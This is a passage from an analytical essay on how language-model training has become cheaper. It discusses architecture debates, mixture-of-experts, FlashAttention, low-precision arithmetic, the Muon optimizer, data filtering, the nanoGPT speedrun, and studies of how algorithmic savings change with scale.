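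LeCun needs an argument about prediction for that. A GPT-style model gives a probability to every token on a fixed list, which works for text because the list is short enough. Video has no such list, since even a small image of 256 by 256 pixels, with three colour values per pixel and 256 levels for each, has about 10^473,000 possible forms. Engineers can avoid this problem by cutting images into patches and predicting them one at a time, but the model then uses much of its computation on details that nobody could predict, such as the exact movement of leaves in the wind.

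LeCun's alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. One network turns the visible part of a scene into a vector, and another is trained to predict the vector for a hidden or future part. The system doesn't have to reproduce the pixels, so it can ignore unpredictable details and keep what matters, such as where a ball is heading. The design needs a safeguard, because a network that gave every scene the same vector would make perfect predictions without learning anything about the scenes.

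This objection applies most directly to models that learn by predicting video. It applies less to a language model with added vision, which can take in images and still predict only text. LeCun's design can also be combined with a GPT-style model. A network that learned from video in his way produces vectors, and engineers could train a connector to pass them to the language model. Even if LeCun is right about how machines should learn from video, companies that build GPT-style models could still benefit.

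Lasting memory and learning on the job are a separate problem, because developers normally fix a model's parameters when training ends. The model can use a correction while the text is in its context window, but the correction is missing from the next conversation unless software saves it and puts it back. Saved notes can hold facts and instructions, but they are a clumsy way to store a skill that takes months of practice. Continual learning, in which the parameters keep changing as the model is used, would be closer to the way people learn, but developers don't yet use it.

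*How I'm thinking about GPT-N* (2022) gives a more general reason to doubt the architecture. It suggests that transformers mostly interpolate, or fill in the gaps between examples they have seen. A network trained on y = x² for x between −1 and 1 may fit the curve closely in that range but be badly wrong at x = 10. Scientific discovery requires rules that hold outside the original data. The essay notes that GPT-3 scored only 35 percent on school-level physics questions, where guessing would score 25 percent.

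GPT-3's physics score is weak evidence about current models, especially since reasoning training began. The essay also predicted that a completely different architecture would soon overtake transformers, but none of the candidates it suggested has done so. People have been too quick to announce the limits of transformers before, though this doesn't prove that transformers can do everything.

LeCun's main claim is about human-like intelligence, a much higher standard than most improvements have to meet. A model might answer questions about a video accurately without being able to predict what happens next, and that would satisfy many users.

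### Larger without becoming different

In *larger language models may disappoint you*, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist (2021) takes a position between the enthusiasts and the critics. nostalgebraist agrees that more compute and data will keep lowering the loss, and that a model with a low enough loss would have a large share of human abilities, but questions how soon this will happen. If the abilities that matter depend on the last small reductions in loss, reaching them could take an absurd amount of compute.

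The essay argues that GPT-3 was more reliable than GPT-2 but had no fundamentally new strengths. On most tests, GPT-3 with a few examples in its prompt did about as well as BERT-Large, a transformer 500 times smaller that researchers had trained on each task. Either GPT-3 had learned far more than the prompts revealed, or its extra size had helped very little.

The essay also questions whether a model learns a new task from the examples in its prompt. A model can't learn French from 100 translated sentences. When GPT-3 failed to translate without examples, its output was often not an attempt at translation, possibly because the prompt hadn't made the task clear. This weakens one of Gwern's main pieces of evidence for the benefits of size, because some of the apparent learning was the model recognising a task it could already do.

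Some of the essay's predictions held up well. Larger models got better at almost everything, and they have been as "highly impactful" as nostalgebraist expected. Nostalgebraist was also right that prompts understate what a model can do. In a note from November 2021, nostalgebraist acknowledged a method that drew much better results from GPT-style models by training the prompt, and post-training later did the same on a larger scale.

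The prediction that abilities would grow gradually was less accurate. The same note mentions early results from BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, in which some scores rose suddenly at around 100 billion parameters. A reader who reviewed the essay later reported that a model with about 500 billion parameters had shown jumps on roughly a quarter of the tasks. *How I'm thinking about GPT-N* replies that such jumps are steep but not truly sudden. Even so, a developer who had tested only smaller models would not have expected them.

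The prediction that failed most clearly was about abstract reasoning. nostalgebraist expected larger models to remain weak at it and wrote that "little will come of it", but reasoning models have since made rapid progress in mathematics and programming. The prediction was only about size, and reinforcement learning may have produced these gains, but Epoch AI suggests that reasoning training would probably have been wasted on a model as small as GPT-2. If so, size made a difference in kind by making a new sort of training worthwhile.

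In *A Bear Case*, Ruthenis (2025) defends a similar view with newer models in mind. Ruthenis predicts that GPT-5 will improve on its predecessor less than that model improved on GPT-4, and that reinforcement learning won't help much where answers are hard to check. The acceleration Epoch AI measured counts against the general expectation of diminishing returns, but Ruthenis dismissed future benchmark gains as "meaningless", so no benchmark could settle the question. The prediction about reinforcement learning is easier to test, though not with measures that rely so heavily on mathematics and programming.

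### Where the positions part

The three positions disagree on four questions that experiments can help to answer:

| Question | Improvement is easy | Cheap gains are bounded | The architecture is the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do savings in training continue? | Yes, because researchers keep finding new ones | Slowly for algorithms, with a ceiling for optimizations | Perhaps, but they don't supply the missing abilities |
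| Is added vision real perception? | Yes, because an image is just another set of vectors | It is a real addition, but efficiency can't measure it | No, because describing a scene is not the same as knowing how it will unfold |
| Do models use long context windows? | Yes, or they will with more training | The methods matter, but nobody has measured how much | Even a window that works well is no substitute for lasting memory |
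| Does size make a model easier to change? | Yes, larger models learn new tasks more readily | Size makes some changes worth more and every experiment more expensive | Size can't overcome the limits of next-token prediction |

To test the savings in training, researchers have to hold the data fixed and compare old and new methods at several sizes. Otherwise, better data or a larger budget can be mistaken for a better algorithm. A fair test of vision needs questions that a model can't answer from the wording or from what is usually true of scenes like the one shown. To test long context, researchers have to repeat the same task with longer and longer inputs, putting the relevant information in different places.

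The question about size is harder because the evidence points both ways. Reasoning training seems to need a fairly large model, which suggests size helps. But Byrnes notes that developers took until 2022 to correct the balance between parameters and data, partly because finding the mistake required many very large training runs. Epoch AI also quotes Alex Paino, who helped pretrain OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". The right change may therefore improve a large model more but also be more expensive to find.

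## How training is made faster

The cost of a training run depends on how many operations it needs and how much the chips charge, in effect, for each one:

training cost ≈ operations × price per chip-hour ÷ operations per chip-hour

A developer can reduce the number of operations in training by using fewer parameters on each token, or by getting the network to learn as much from fewer tokens. Better software and less precise arithmetic have a compute-equivalent gain of only 1, but they still make training cheaper because each chip does more operations per hour.

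### Using only part of the network

A mixture-of-experts layer, the kind used in gpt-oss, sends each token through only a few of its experts. A small trained network called the router scores the experts for each token, and the layer adds up the outputs of the highest-scoring ones, weighted by score. Without correction, the router tends to send most tokens to the same few experts and leave the others poorly trained, so developers adjust it to spread tokens more evenly.

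By the rule of six, training the larger gpt-oss model takes about 31 billion operations per token. A model of the same size that used all its parameters for every token would take about 700 billion, or 23 times as many, but it would also be better. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes estimates that the saving for the same quality is 2 to 3 times. The lower figure comes from experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, and the higher one allows for refinements in DeepSeek-V3 that a commenter pointed out. The chips also have to hold all the experts in memory, and tokens have to travel between chips to reach them, which the operation count leaves out.

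A developer can convert a finished model into a mixture-of-experts model by copying its feed-forward blocks and training the copies until they specialise. But this takes a good deal of further training and doesn't recover the money spent on the original run, so most of the benefit goes to the next model.

### Getting more out of each chip

Attention is slow partly because it moves so much data to and from memory. For an input of 2,048 tokens, the scores form a square table with about 4 million cells, and each layer has many such tables. Older software wrote each table to the chip's large main memory and read it back to turn the scores into weights. Chips do arithmetic much faster than they move data, so they spent a lot of time waiting for data.

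FlashAttention avoids storing the table by working through the scores in small blocks that fit in the chip's fast internal memory. Every weight depends on the sum of a whole row, which isn't known until the last block, so FlashAttention keeps a running sum and rescales its partial result as each new block comes in. The final result is the same as it would be with the stored table, apart from rounding.

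Byrnes cites a threefold increase in training speed for some set-ups and less for others. The gain depends on how much of the running time attention took originally. If attention takes 30 percent of the running time, making it three times as fast shortens the whole run by only 20 percent. FlashAttention computes the same function as standard attention, so developers can use it in a finished model without retraining.

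Low-precision arithmetic stores numbers in fewer bits. Sixteen bits can represent 65,536 values, 8 bits can represent 256, and 4 bits only 16. Shorter numbers take less time to move and multiply. NVIDIA's H100, a chip many developers use for training, has a top speed of about 990 trillion operations a second with 16-bit numbers and twice that with 8-bit ones. To limit rounding errors, the software gives each small group of numbers its own scaling factor and keeps the most sensitive steps at higher precision.

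DeepSeek trained V3 largely in 8-bit arithmetic in 2024. In 2025, NVIDIA reported that it had trained a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens, mostly in 4-bit arithmetic, with results comparable to an 8-bit run. The test was long, but the model was fairly small, and NVIDIA sells the chips that support the 4-bit format.

Training rarely speeds up by the full factor of two in the chip's specification. In February 2026, nanochat, an open project for training small language models cheaply, moved most of its layers to 8-bit arithmetic. Training steps became much faster, but the model learned slightly less from each one. The time needed to match GPT-2 fell from 3.04 hours to 2.91, or about 4 percent, and part of that gain may have come from a change in the model's size made at the same time.

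Developers can also round a finished model's parameters to fewer bits, as OpenAI did with the experts in gpt-oss. This makes the model cheaper to run, but methods that lower the cost of training can only help new training runs.

### Learning more from each token

During training, software calculates the gradient, which describes how a small change to each parameter would affect the loss. The optimizer is the rule that uses the gradient to change the parameters. Adam, the usual choice for years, sets the step size for each parameter separately. Muon treats each matrix of parameters as a whole. *Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, 2024) describes Muon and credits it partly to earlier work by Bernstein and Newhouse.

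Any change to a matrix is a sum of simple changes, each with its own direction and strength. A few of these are usually much stronger than the rest. Muon makes all the strengths roughly equal, so the network also learns from directions that would otherwise have little effect. In symbols, the gradient (averaged over recent steps) is G = USVᵀ, where S holds the strengths, and Muon replaces it with something close to UVᵀ.

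Calculating U and V directly would be too slow. Muon instead scales G down to a standard size, calls the result X, and repeats one formula five times:

X ← 3.4445 X − 4.7750 (XXᵀ)X + 2.0315 (XXᵀ)²X

This changes only the strengths, not the directions. A strength of 0.1 becomes 0.34 after one round and 0.99 after two. The strengths end up between about 0.68 and 1.13 rather than at exactly 1, and Jordan found that this is good enough.

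Jordan reports that a model learns about 1.5 times as much from each token with Muon as with Adam, and that Muon uses less memory and adds less than 2 percent to the running time. Large developers have used it. METR (2026) lists Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot, and GLM-4.5 among the models trained with Muon, although adoption alone doesn't show how big the gain is for models that large. An optimizer is used only during training, so a developer can use Muon to train an old model further but can't recover what the first run wasted.

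Better-filtered data also lets a model learn more from each token. To make FineWeb-Edu, a widely used training set, researchers had a language model rate a sample of web pages for educational value. They then trained a much smaller model to imitate the ratings, ran it over a huge collection of web text, and kept the pages that scored well.

Gundlach estimates the gain from this data using a 2024 replication of GPT-2 that was trained on it. The replication matched the original on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible ending to a passage, after fewer than 30 billion tokens, while the original was probably trained on about 100 billion. Part of that difference comes from repetition, because GPT-2 was trained on the same text around ten times and a model learns less from text it has already seen. Gundlach puts the gain from quality alone at 2 to 4 times. Even that gain may not carry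 over to other tests, because educational text may be closer to the material in HellaSwag.

In March 2026, nanochat switched from FineWeb-Edu to another filtered collection, NVIDIA's ClimbMix, and its record training time fell from 2.76 hours to 2.02. This 27 percent cut was about three times the combined effect of the two previous improvements, 8-bit arithmetic and a larger batch size. A finished model can also benefit from better data if its developer trains it further, but most of its training has already been done on the old data.

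### From $43,000 to $73

nanochat shows what these methods can do together. In 2019, OpenAI trained the largest version of GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, on 32 of Google's TPU v3 processors for 168 hours. At $8 an hour each, that cost about $43,000. In January 2026, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, in *Beating GPT-2 for &lt;&lt;$100*, reported doing slightly better with eight H100s in 3.04 hours. At about $24 an hour for all eight, the cost was $73. He compared the models on CORE, a score that combines 22 tests of reasoning and knowledge. GPT-2 scored 0.2565 and nanochat 0.2585.

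Karpathy says that the gains came "from everywhere". Byrnes divides the 600-fold fall like this:

600 = 6 (cheaper hardware) × 5 (learning algorithms) × 2.5 (optimizations) × 8 (better data)

This is a guess, and Byrnes says he didn't check the details. The factors multiply to exactly 600 because he chose them to.

Still, published figures suggest that a dollar bought roughly 6 times as much computation on an H100 as on a TPU v3. The TPU v3 could do 420 trillion operations a second for $8 an hour, and the H100 does about 990 trillion in 16-bit arithmetic for $3. Gundlach's estimate is 11 times, but it uses a top speed that the H100 normally reaches only in 8-bit arithmetic, which nanochat's January run didn't use.

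That run took about 4.3 × 10¹⁹ operations. GPT-2's total is uncertain because OpenAI never said how many passes its training made over the data. Ten passes would have taken about 9 × 10²⁰ operations, and twenty about 1.9 × 10²¹, so the number of operations fell by a factor of roughly 20 to 45. Byrnes's factors for algorithms and data multiply to 40, near the top of this range. Optimizations account for the remaining factor of between 2 and 5.

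So the guess is plausible overall. The least certain part is the split between algorithms and data, because nanochat changed both and nobody has trained a model that changes only one of them, such as GPT-2's original design on FineWeb-Edu.

### The nanoGPT speedrun

The nanoGPT speedrun is a public contest that makes it possible to study algorithms with the data held fixed. Contestants train a language model on eight H100 GPUs until its loss on a standard sample of web text is 3.28 or lower, and the fastest time wins. They may change almost anything except the stream of training and test tokens. Because results vary from run to run, they have to submit enough runs to show that the average loss meets the target. Since early 2025, the rules have also banned some software settings that save a few seconds of training by adding half an hour of preparation.

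The starting point was Karpathy's May 2024 replication of the smallest GPT-2 (124 million parameters), which took 45 minutes. By May 2026, the record was around 82 seconds. *modded nanoGPT WR* (djdumpling, 2026) describes a submission that took 81.2 seconds, about 33 times as fast as Karpathy's replication.

The largest single steps came in the first six months:

| Date | Main change | Record, in minutes | Speedup |
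|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | Better learning rate, and a newer way of encoding each token's position | 45 to 31.4 | 1.43 |
| October 2024 | Muon | 31.4 to 24.9 | 1.26 |
| October 2024 | Several newer design choices in the layers, including a different function in the feed-forward blocks | 22.3 to 15.2 | 1.47 |
| November 2024 | Extra connections that carry early information to later layers | 10.8 to 8.2 | 1.32 |
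| November 2024 | Much longer training sequences, with software that skips unneeded attention | 7.2 to 5.03 | 1.43 |

Together these made training about 5 times as fast. The rest of the 33-fold gain came from more than 70 smaller steps.

Most of the improvement came from needing less computation. Jordan reports that by early 2025 the run took 3 minutes and 0.73 billion tokens, compared with 45 minutes and 10 billion tokens at the start. Gundlach estimated the operations in each record and found that everything else made training only about 1.1 times faster over the whole contest. This must be a net figure, because a new version of PyTorch, the software that runs the training, gave a 9 percent improvement by itself. Some of the other changes probably left the chips less busy. The starting code already used FlashAttention and other good software, so the contest is little guide to how much those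 helped when they were new.

Later gains were smaller and more specific. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* lists 16 changes from mid-2025, none of which saved more than about 4 seconds. FlashAttention 3, a version written for newer chips, saved about 3 seconds. Another change let the model subtract some of its early layers' output just before predicting a token, because information that helps later layers doesn't always help the prediction. The author, who had been studying language models in spare time for about six months, came up with most of the changes. This suggests that an amateur could still find gains after a year of intense competition.

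By 2026 speedups were harder to find. djdumpling and two classmates tried a couple of dozen ideas, and only one set a record. Halving the width of the feed-forward blocks saved 13 seconds, but it raised the loss by 0.04, which was far too much. The idea that worked removes from each attention output some of the information the token already carries, and lets the network learn how much to remove. It added 36 parameters and lowered the loss slightly, so the team could cut 30 of the 1,440 scheduled training steps, which saved about 0.6 seconds.

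### Was the starting point too weak?

One objection is that the contest began from an outdated model. If so, much of the early progress came from adopting methods that large developers already used, and a frontier model would have far less to gain.

The contest's history supports much of this. METR, with help from an AI model, classified 77 records that together made training 31 times as fast. Ideas that contestants took directly from existing papers or software made it 6.7 times as fast, ideas they adapted 3.0 times, and ideas they invented 1.6 times. Muon was the only invention among the first 20 records. A developer who already used every published method that works could therefore hope for a speedup closer to 1.6 times than to 31 times, perhaps with some further gain from adapting existing ideas.

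Progress continued after the catching up. Between February 2025 and May 2026 the record fell from about 180 seconds to 81, a speedup of 1.8 times a year, and METR finds that about a third of the records after the first 20 or so were inventions. Contestants still missed some simple things for months. For example, METR describes how an AI system called Station discovered that the compiled code had been ignoring one of the attention settings. But some of the later gains come from fitting the training more closely to one small model and one target.

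Useful methods can also fail in the contest. djdumpling found that several new optimizers failed because they need more than 1,500 steps to warm up, which is longer than the whole run. That warm-up would hardly matter in a run of 100,000 steps.

A better test starts from a modern recipe, as Peng, Gigant and Quesnelle (2026) did in *Efficient Pre-Training with Token Superposition*. They trained a mixture-of-experts model with 10 billion parameters, about 1 billion of which are used on each token. For the first quarter of the training steps, they averaged the vectors of each group of 16 neighbouring tokens into one and trained the network to predict which tokens came in the next group, but not their order. This processes 16 times as much text with the same computation. They then returned to ordinary next-token training, and the finished model had the same design as one trained in the usual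 way.

Ordinary training took 12,311 chip-hours. The new method reached a slightly lower loss in 4,768, about 2.6 times as fast, and did a little better on all four of the main tests. So a fairly modern recipe still had a large gain left in it, from a simple change. (Another group had published nearly the same method earlier.)

However, the faster run used 2 trillion tokens instead of 1.05 trillion. When Peng and colleagues gave both methods the same 105 billion tokens in a smaller comparison, with 3 billion parameters, ordinary training took 2.5 times as long but reached a lower loss (2.640 compared with 2.676). The faster method saves compute by using more text, so it would help least where good text is scarce. The ordinary runs used a version of Adam, and using Muon instead might have narrowed the gap.

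The objection therefore holds for most of the speedrun's 33-fold gain, but substantial improvements are still possible once a recipe is up to date. Whether this is true for the largest models is still an open question, because companies rarely publish comparisons at that size.

### Which savings can run out

Using chips more fully can speed up training only until they reach full capacity. The eight chips in nanochat's January run completed about 50 percent of the 16-bit operations they were capable of, so better software could at most have doubled their speed. *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims* gives similar figures for large runs, with 55 percent for a 2024 run on 12,000 chips and 39 percent for Meta's Llama 4 in 2025. Full use of the chips would make the Llama 4 run only about 2.6 times as fast, and even that is out of reach because chips that work together have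 to spend some time exchanging data.

Speedups from using fewer bits per number are also limited. Going from 16 bits to 4 can make arithmetic up to four times as fast on a chip designed for it, and going from 4 to 1 could at most quadruple the speed again. Long before numbers reach 1 bit, rounding may harm learning enough to cancel the gain. FlashAttention and its successors can't save more than the time attention takes. These limits apply to a given chip and training setup, so new hardware can make further speedups possible.

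Mixture-of-experts layers have a less definite limit. Designers can keep adding experts to a network while using the same number for each token, but memory use and traffic between chips grow, and each expert is trained on a smaller share of the data.

No one knows how to calculate a limit on improvements to learning algorithms and data. The minimum loss in the scaling law doesn't determine how little computation a model needs to reach a given loss above it. Gundlach thinks the computation and data needed could fall by several more orders of magnitude, especially if developers make larger changes to the architecture. This is speculation, and the speedrun so far gives it only limited support. Training became 15 times as fast in the first eight months, but its speed only a little more than doubled over the next 16.

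## How far the savings in training depend on scale

The nanoGPT speedrun measures savings on a model with 124 million parameters. The same methods may not save the same proportion of compute on a much larger model. Some savings grow with the training budget and others seem to shrink, so an estimate of progress can depend heavily on the size of the models used to make it.

### Accounting for a factor of 22,000

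The estimate Byrnes disputes, that compute needs halve about every eight months, comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024). They used published results for about 200 models from 2012 to 2023 to fit a scaling law in which efficiency improves steadily over time. Halving every eight months means a 2.8-fold saving each year, or about 22,000-fold over the period. Gundlach and colleagues cite Whitfill's argument that models with larger budgets also tended to be more efficient, and that correcting for this could make the estimate about ten times smaller.

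Ho and colleagues' method doesn't identify which inventions produced the savings. To find them, Gundlach and colleagues took a modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters, swapped one component at a time for an older or simpler alternative, and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach a loss of 5.3. Rescaling the numbers in each layer before the main calculation instead of after it gave the largest gain, 1.87 times. Using Adam instead of a simpler optimizer gave a gain of 1.67 times, a newer way of encoding each token's position 1.44 times, and a newer function in the feed-forward blocks 1.17 times. Different schedules for the learning rate, which sets how far the parameters move at each step, changed the result by less than 5 percent.

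They also compared the modern transformer with a long short-term memory network, or LSTM, the leading design before transformers. An LSTM reads text one token at a time and carries forward a running summary instead of using attention. By multiplying the separate gains, they predicted that the modern transformer would be 21.7 times as efficient as the LSTM, but they measured it to be 7.9 times as efficient.

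Improvements can overlap, and an old component may work worse in a modern network than in the one it was designed for. Four changes made to transformers since 2017 fell similarly short, with a predicted gain of 3.55 and a measured gain of 1.33. But these measured figures come from curves fitted across several model sizes. In individual training runs, the gain was 2.7 for the four changes and 5.9 for the whole step from the LSTM. The four changes may combine fairly well, but the shortfall for the whole step is large by either measure. A developer can't estimate the value of a new recipe by multiplying the published gains of its parts.

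Gundlach and colleagues add estimates from other publications for three things they didn't test: 2 times for mixture-of-experts layers, about 3 for better data and about 1.6 for better ways of cutting text into tokens. This brings the total to only about 76 times, leaving a factor of 290 unexplained.

### Why a gain can grow with the budget

The transformer's 7.9-fold advantage applies only to a target loss of 5.3. When Gundlach and colleagues lowered the target to 4.4, the advantage rose to 29-fold. According to the scaling law, the gain grows because the two networks improve at different rates as they get more compute.

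Suppose that an old method with compute C reaches a loss of A × C^(−a) above the floor, and a new method with compute C′ reaches B × C′^(−b). The two reach the same loss when

B × C′^(−b) = A × C^(−a)

Solving for C′ gives a constant times C^(a/b). The compute-equivalent gain is C divided by C′, so

gain = constant × C^(1 − a/b)

If a and b are equal, the exponent is zero and the gain is the same at every budget. If b is larger, the gain grows with compute. With a = 0.05 and b = 0.06, the exponent is 1 − 5/6, or 1/6, so a thousandfold rise in compute multiplies the gain by 1,000^(1/6), or about 3.2. A twofold gain at the smaller budget would become a more than sixfold gain at the larger one.

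In this formula, C is the old method's compute. If the new method's compute rises a thousandfold instead, the exponent is b/a − 1 and the gain grows about fourfold.

Gundlach and colleagues estimate the exponent at 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the modern transformer, so the gain should grow roughly as compute^0.28. On their fitted curve, the LSTM needs about 100 times as much compute to reach a loss of 4.4 as to reach 5.3. The gain should then grow by a factor of 3.6, which is close to the measured rise from 7.9 to 29.

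The savings from most of the other changes tested did not grow with scale. A 2017-style transformer had an exponent of 0.089, so its disadvantage against the modern one changes little with scale. The gap between Adam and the simpler optimizer also stayed about the same.

### From 29 million parameters to the frontier

The largest model in these experiments had 29 million parameters. Gundlach and colleagues used 40 tokens per parameter, so training it took about 2 × 10¹⁷ operations, estimated at six operations per parameter for each token. They extend their curves to 1.3 × 10²² operations, more than 60,000 times as many, which is their figure for a notable model's budget in 2023.

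At that budget, they estimate that moving from the LSTM to an early transformer saves a factor of 352. Correcting the balance between parameters and data saves a further factor of 3.7, and the remaining changes, including mixture-of-experts layers, save a factor of 2.6. Multiplied together, these savings come to about 3,360. Ho and colleagues' figure of 22,000 is only 6.5 times larger.

The extrapolation is sensitive to the difference between the two exponents, though. If that difference were 25 percent smaller or larger, the total could be as low as 485 or as high as 35,860, even with the loss at 10¹⁶ operations held to its measured value. Researchers have also published little about how to train large LSTMs, and better settings might narrow the gap. The experiments give good evidence that the transformer's advantage grows over the range tested, but weak evidence about how large it is at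 the frontier.

The savings from correcting Kaplan and colleagues' advice on balancing parameters and data also grow with scale. By Gundlach and colleagues' formula, following the old advice wastes almost no compute at 10¹⁹ operations, but it takes 3.7 times as much compute as the better balance at 1.3 × 10²² operations and about 11 times as much at the scale of GPT-3's training. These are the losses for a developer who followed the advice exactly, and it is unclear how many did.

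When gains grow with scale, the rate of progress also depends on which model is used as the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever-larger transformers with mixture-of-experts layers, all using the same methods. The efficiency of these models rises by about 63 percent a year relative to an LSTM, but stays at twice that of a transformer without experts. A developer who already uses transformers can therefore increase the saving relative to an LSTM only by training a larger model.

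Josephson (2025) reaches a similar conclusion in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, based on experiments by a University of Chicago team. The team used a version of GPT-2 with about 165 million parameters to test three improvements expected to work at any size: a method of keeping the numbers in each layer in a stable range, a newer position encoding, and FlashAttention. Together they gave a gain of about 3.5 times. Josephson contrasts this with a gain of 10 to 50 times or more for the transformer at large scale, and suggests that improvements that depend on scale account for perhaps 99 percent of the total gain.

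The comparison supports the idea that the transformer is important, but it is a weak test of whether gains depend on scale, because the team tested only one model size and relied partly on earlier publications to classify the improvements. Some of the 3.5-fold gain may also come from FlashAttention saving time rather than reducing the number of operations. Multi-query attention, another of the improvements, gave no gain in training, but it is meant to save memory when large models run.

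Mixture-of-experts layers may be a better example of a recent improvement whose value grows with scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, an essay on future AI progress, cites one study that estimates a gain of 7 times at 10²² operations and another that estimates 20 times at 10²⁰. Both studies find that the gain rises with compute, but they disagree too much for either number to be reliable. If the trend is right, the factor of 2 that Gundlach and colleagues use is too low for large models.

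The essay also cites a contrary result, in which filtering the training data helped at small compute budgets but helped less as compute grew, until unfiltered data was best. One possible reason is that strict filtering leaves less text, so a long training run has to repeat it. The result makes it risky to assume that the data savings in nanochat would carry over to a frontier model.

### Gains that may shrink

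If an improvement helps larger models less, small experiments will make progress look easier than it is. Researchers have studied this most closely for optimizers, and they disagree about whether the benefit of one optimizer, Muon, shrinks as models grow.

In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) compared ten newer optimizers with AdamW, the standard version of Adam, on models with 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters. To make the comparison fair, they tuned each optimizer separately, changing one setting at a time and keeping any change that clearly lowered the loss. They then estimated how many tokens AdamW would have needed to match each result.

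Part of the reported advantage of newer optimizers came from poor settings for AdamW. Changing only the learning rate in a widely used recipe based on GPT-3 made a model with 100 million parameters train up to twice as fast. No newer optimizer was more than 1.4 times as fast as a well-tuned AdamW. Muon's advantage fell to about 1.1 times at 1.2 billion parameters, and at that size Muon no longer improved average scores on other tests. A scaling law fitted to 16 runs predicts that Muon would be slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters with about 20 training tokens per parameter, but Wen and colleagues didn't train a model that large.

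They also found that the advantage of Muon and similar optimizers grew with the amount of data. This makes the savings for frontier models harder to forecast, because developers increase both parameters and data. Muon did best when data was relatively scarce, but another optimizer, SOAP, overtook it when the models trained on far more text.

Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, argue that the shrinking advantage comes from using the wrong settings for larger models. They tuned each optimizer on a small model, then used rules to adjust the learning rate and weight decay as the networks became wider. Weight decay pulls the parameters slightly towards zero at every step. With these rules, Muon stayed about 1.4 times as efficient as AdamW from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. When they adjusted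 Muon's settings the way that suits AdamW, Muon was less than 1.1 times as efficient as AdamW at the largest size.

This is a plausible explanation for Wen and colleagues' result, but it doesn't prove they made this mistake. They chose the settings for their largest models with a formula fitted to smaller ones. They checked the formula for AdamW with a full search at 1.2 billion parameters, but don't describe a similar check for Muon. The two studies also used different data and batch sizes (the amount of text the model processes before each change to its parameters).

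The disagreement is hard to settle because the differences in loss are small. Qiu and colleagues calculate that, with a scaling exponent of 0.05, a 2 percent change in loss corresponds to a change of about 40 percent in estimated compute. By the same reasoning, the difference between a gain of 1.1 and one of 1.4 is about 1.2 percent of the loss. Slightly poor settings for either optimizer could hide or create a difference that small.

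*Tune the Baseline First* (2026) found the same problem with a version of Muon that varies the weight decay during training. When the researchers tuned ordinary Muon properly, the benefit shrank to about a tenth of what it had first appeared to be. The remaining benefit grew with model size, but they tested only three sizes, the largest with 94 million parameters, so this is weak evidence about large models.

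Evidence from much larger runs is more favourable to Muon. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) describes a mixture-of-experts model with 72 billion parameters, about 8 billion of them used on each token, trained on a trillion tokens. Muon reached a lower final loss than AdamW and did better on later tests while using batches twice as large for most of training. Larger batches let developers spread the work over more chips. These results make it less likely that Muon's advantage generally disappears by 7 billion parameters. However, the model also replaces some of its attention layers with another design, and the results don't show how much compute Muon saved.

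A saving in training steps can shrink or disappear when measured in hours. *Scaling Muon for Diffusion Transformers* (2026) compares Muon and AdamW on image-generating models with 1.3 to 15 billion parameters. Muon lowered the loss more per step at every size, but its steps took longer, and AdamW reached the same loss sooner during much of the training. These are not GPT-style models, and better software might make Muon's steps faster.

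A lower pretraining loss also may not produce a better finished model. In *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap*, Li, Gai and colleagues (2026) trained models further on particular tasks. Muon did better when the models had been pretrained on relatively little data, but AdamW overtook it when there was enough data. For larger models, the reversal came at fewer tokens per parameter. If this holds for frontier models, an optimizer that saves compute during pretraining could make the finished model worse.

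### Catching up and moving ahead

Comparisons of finished models can include sizes that researchers can't afford to train for an experiment. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) examined 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, using scores on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test, corrected for guessing. It estimated how much of each score was associated with training compute, release date and developer, and attributed the remaining differences to individual models.

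On average, ten times as much compute multiplied a model's odds of answering correctly by 2.2, which would raise a score of 50 percent to about 69 percent. Improvements during the period in methods shared across the industry had the same effect as 7.5 times as much compute. Some companies' models also did much better than those of small developers that used the same amount of compute. Microsoft's models performed as if they had used about 60 times as much.

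At the frontier, growth in compute outweighed these savings. The best model early in the data, Meta's Llama 2 70B, scored 30.2 percent. The best at the end, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, scored 84.6 percent and used an estimated 5,000 times as much training compute. If shared methods made compute 7.5 times as effective, effective compute grew about 37,500-fold, and on a logarithmic scale, about four-fifths of that growth came from compute itself. Mertens and colleagues estimate that compute accounts for 80 to 90 percent of frontier performance.

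This estimate may be somewhat too high. Among the larger models from major developers, ten times as much compute gave only about 60 percent of the average benefit. At that rate, GPT-4.5's extra compute would explain about 70 percent of its improvement over Llama 2, whereas the main calculation by Mertens and colleagues implies that it explains all of it. The calculation also relies on an outside estimate of the compute used to train GPT-4.5, because OpenAI hasn't published the figure. Compute remained the main factor when they left out models whose compute figures came from the same source.

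The analysis also can't separate the effect of a larger compute budget from that of a method that only helps at larger budgets. If the best mixture-of-experts design saves more compute in bigger models, some of its benefit will be counted as an effect of more compute. The analysis also excludes reasoning models, so it provides little evidence about the gains from reinforcement learning since 2024.

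The savings are very different for models that match an old result. Early in the period, the smallest model from a major developer to reach a corrected score of 15 percent used about 10²³·¹ operations. By the end, the smallest used about 10²¹·⁴, or about 50 times fewer. Including small developers raises the reduction to about 8,000 times. Over roughly 26 months, these reductions equal a factor of about 6 a year for major developers and about 60 a year when small developers are included.

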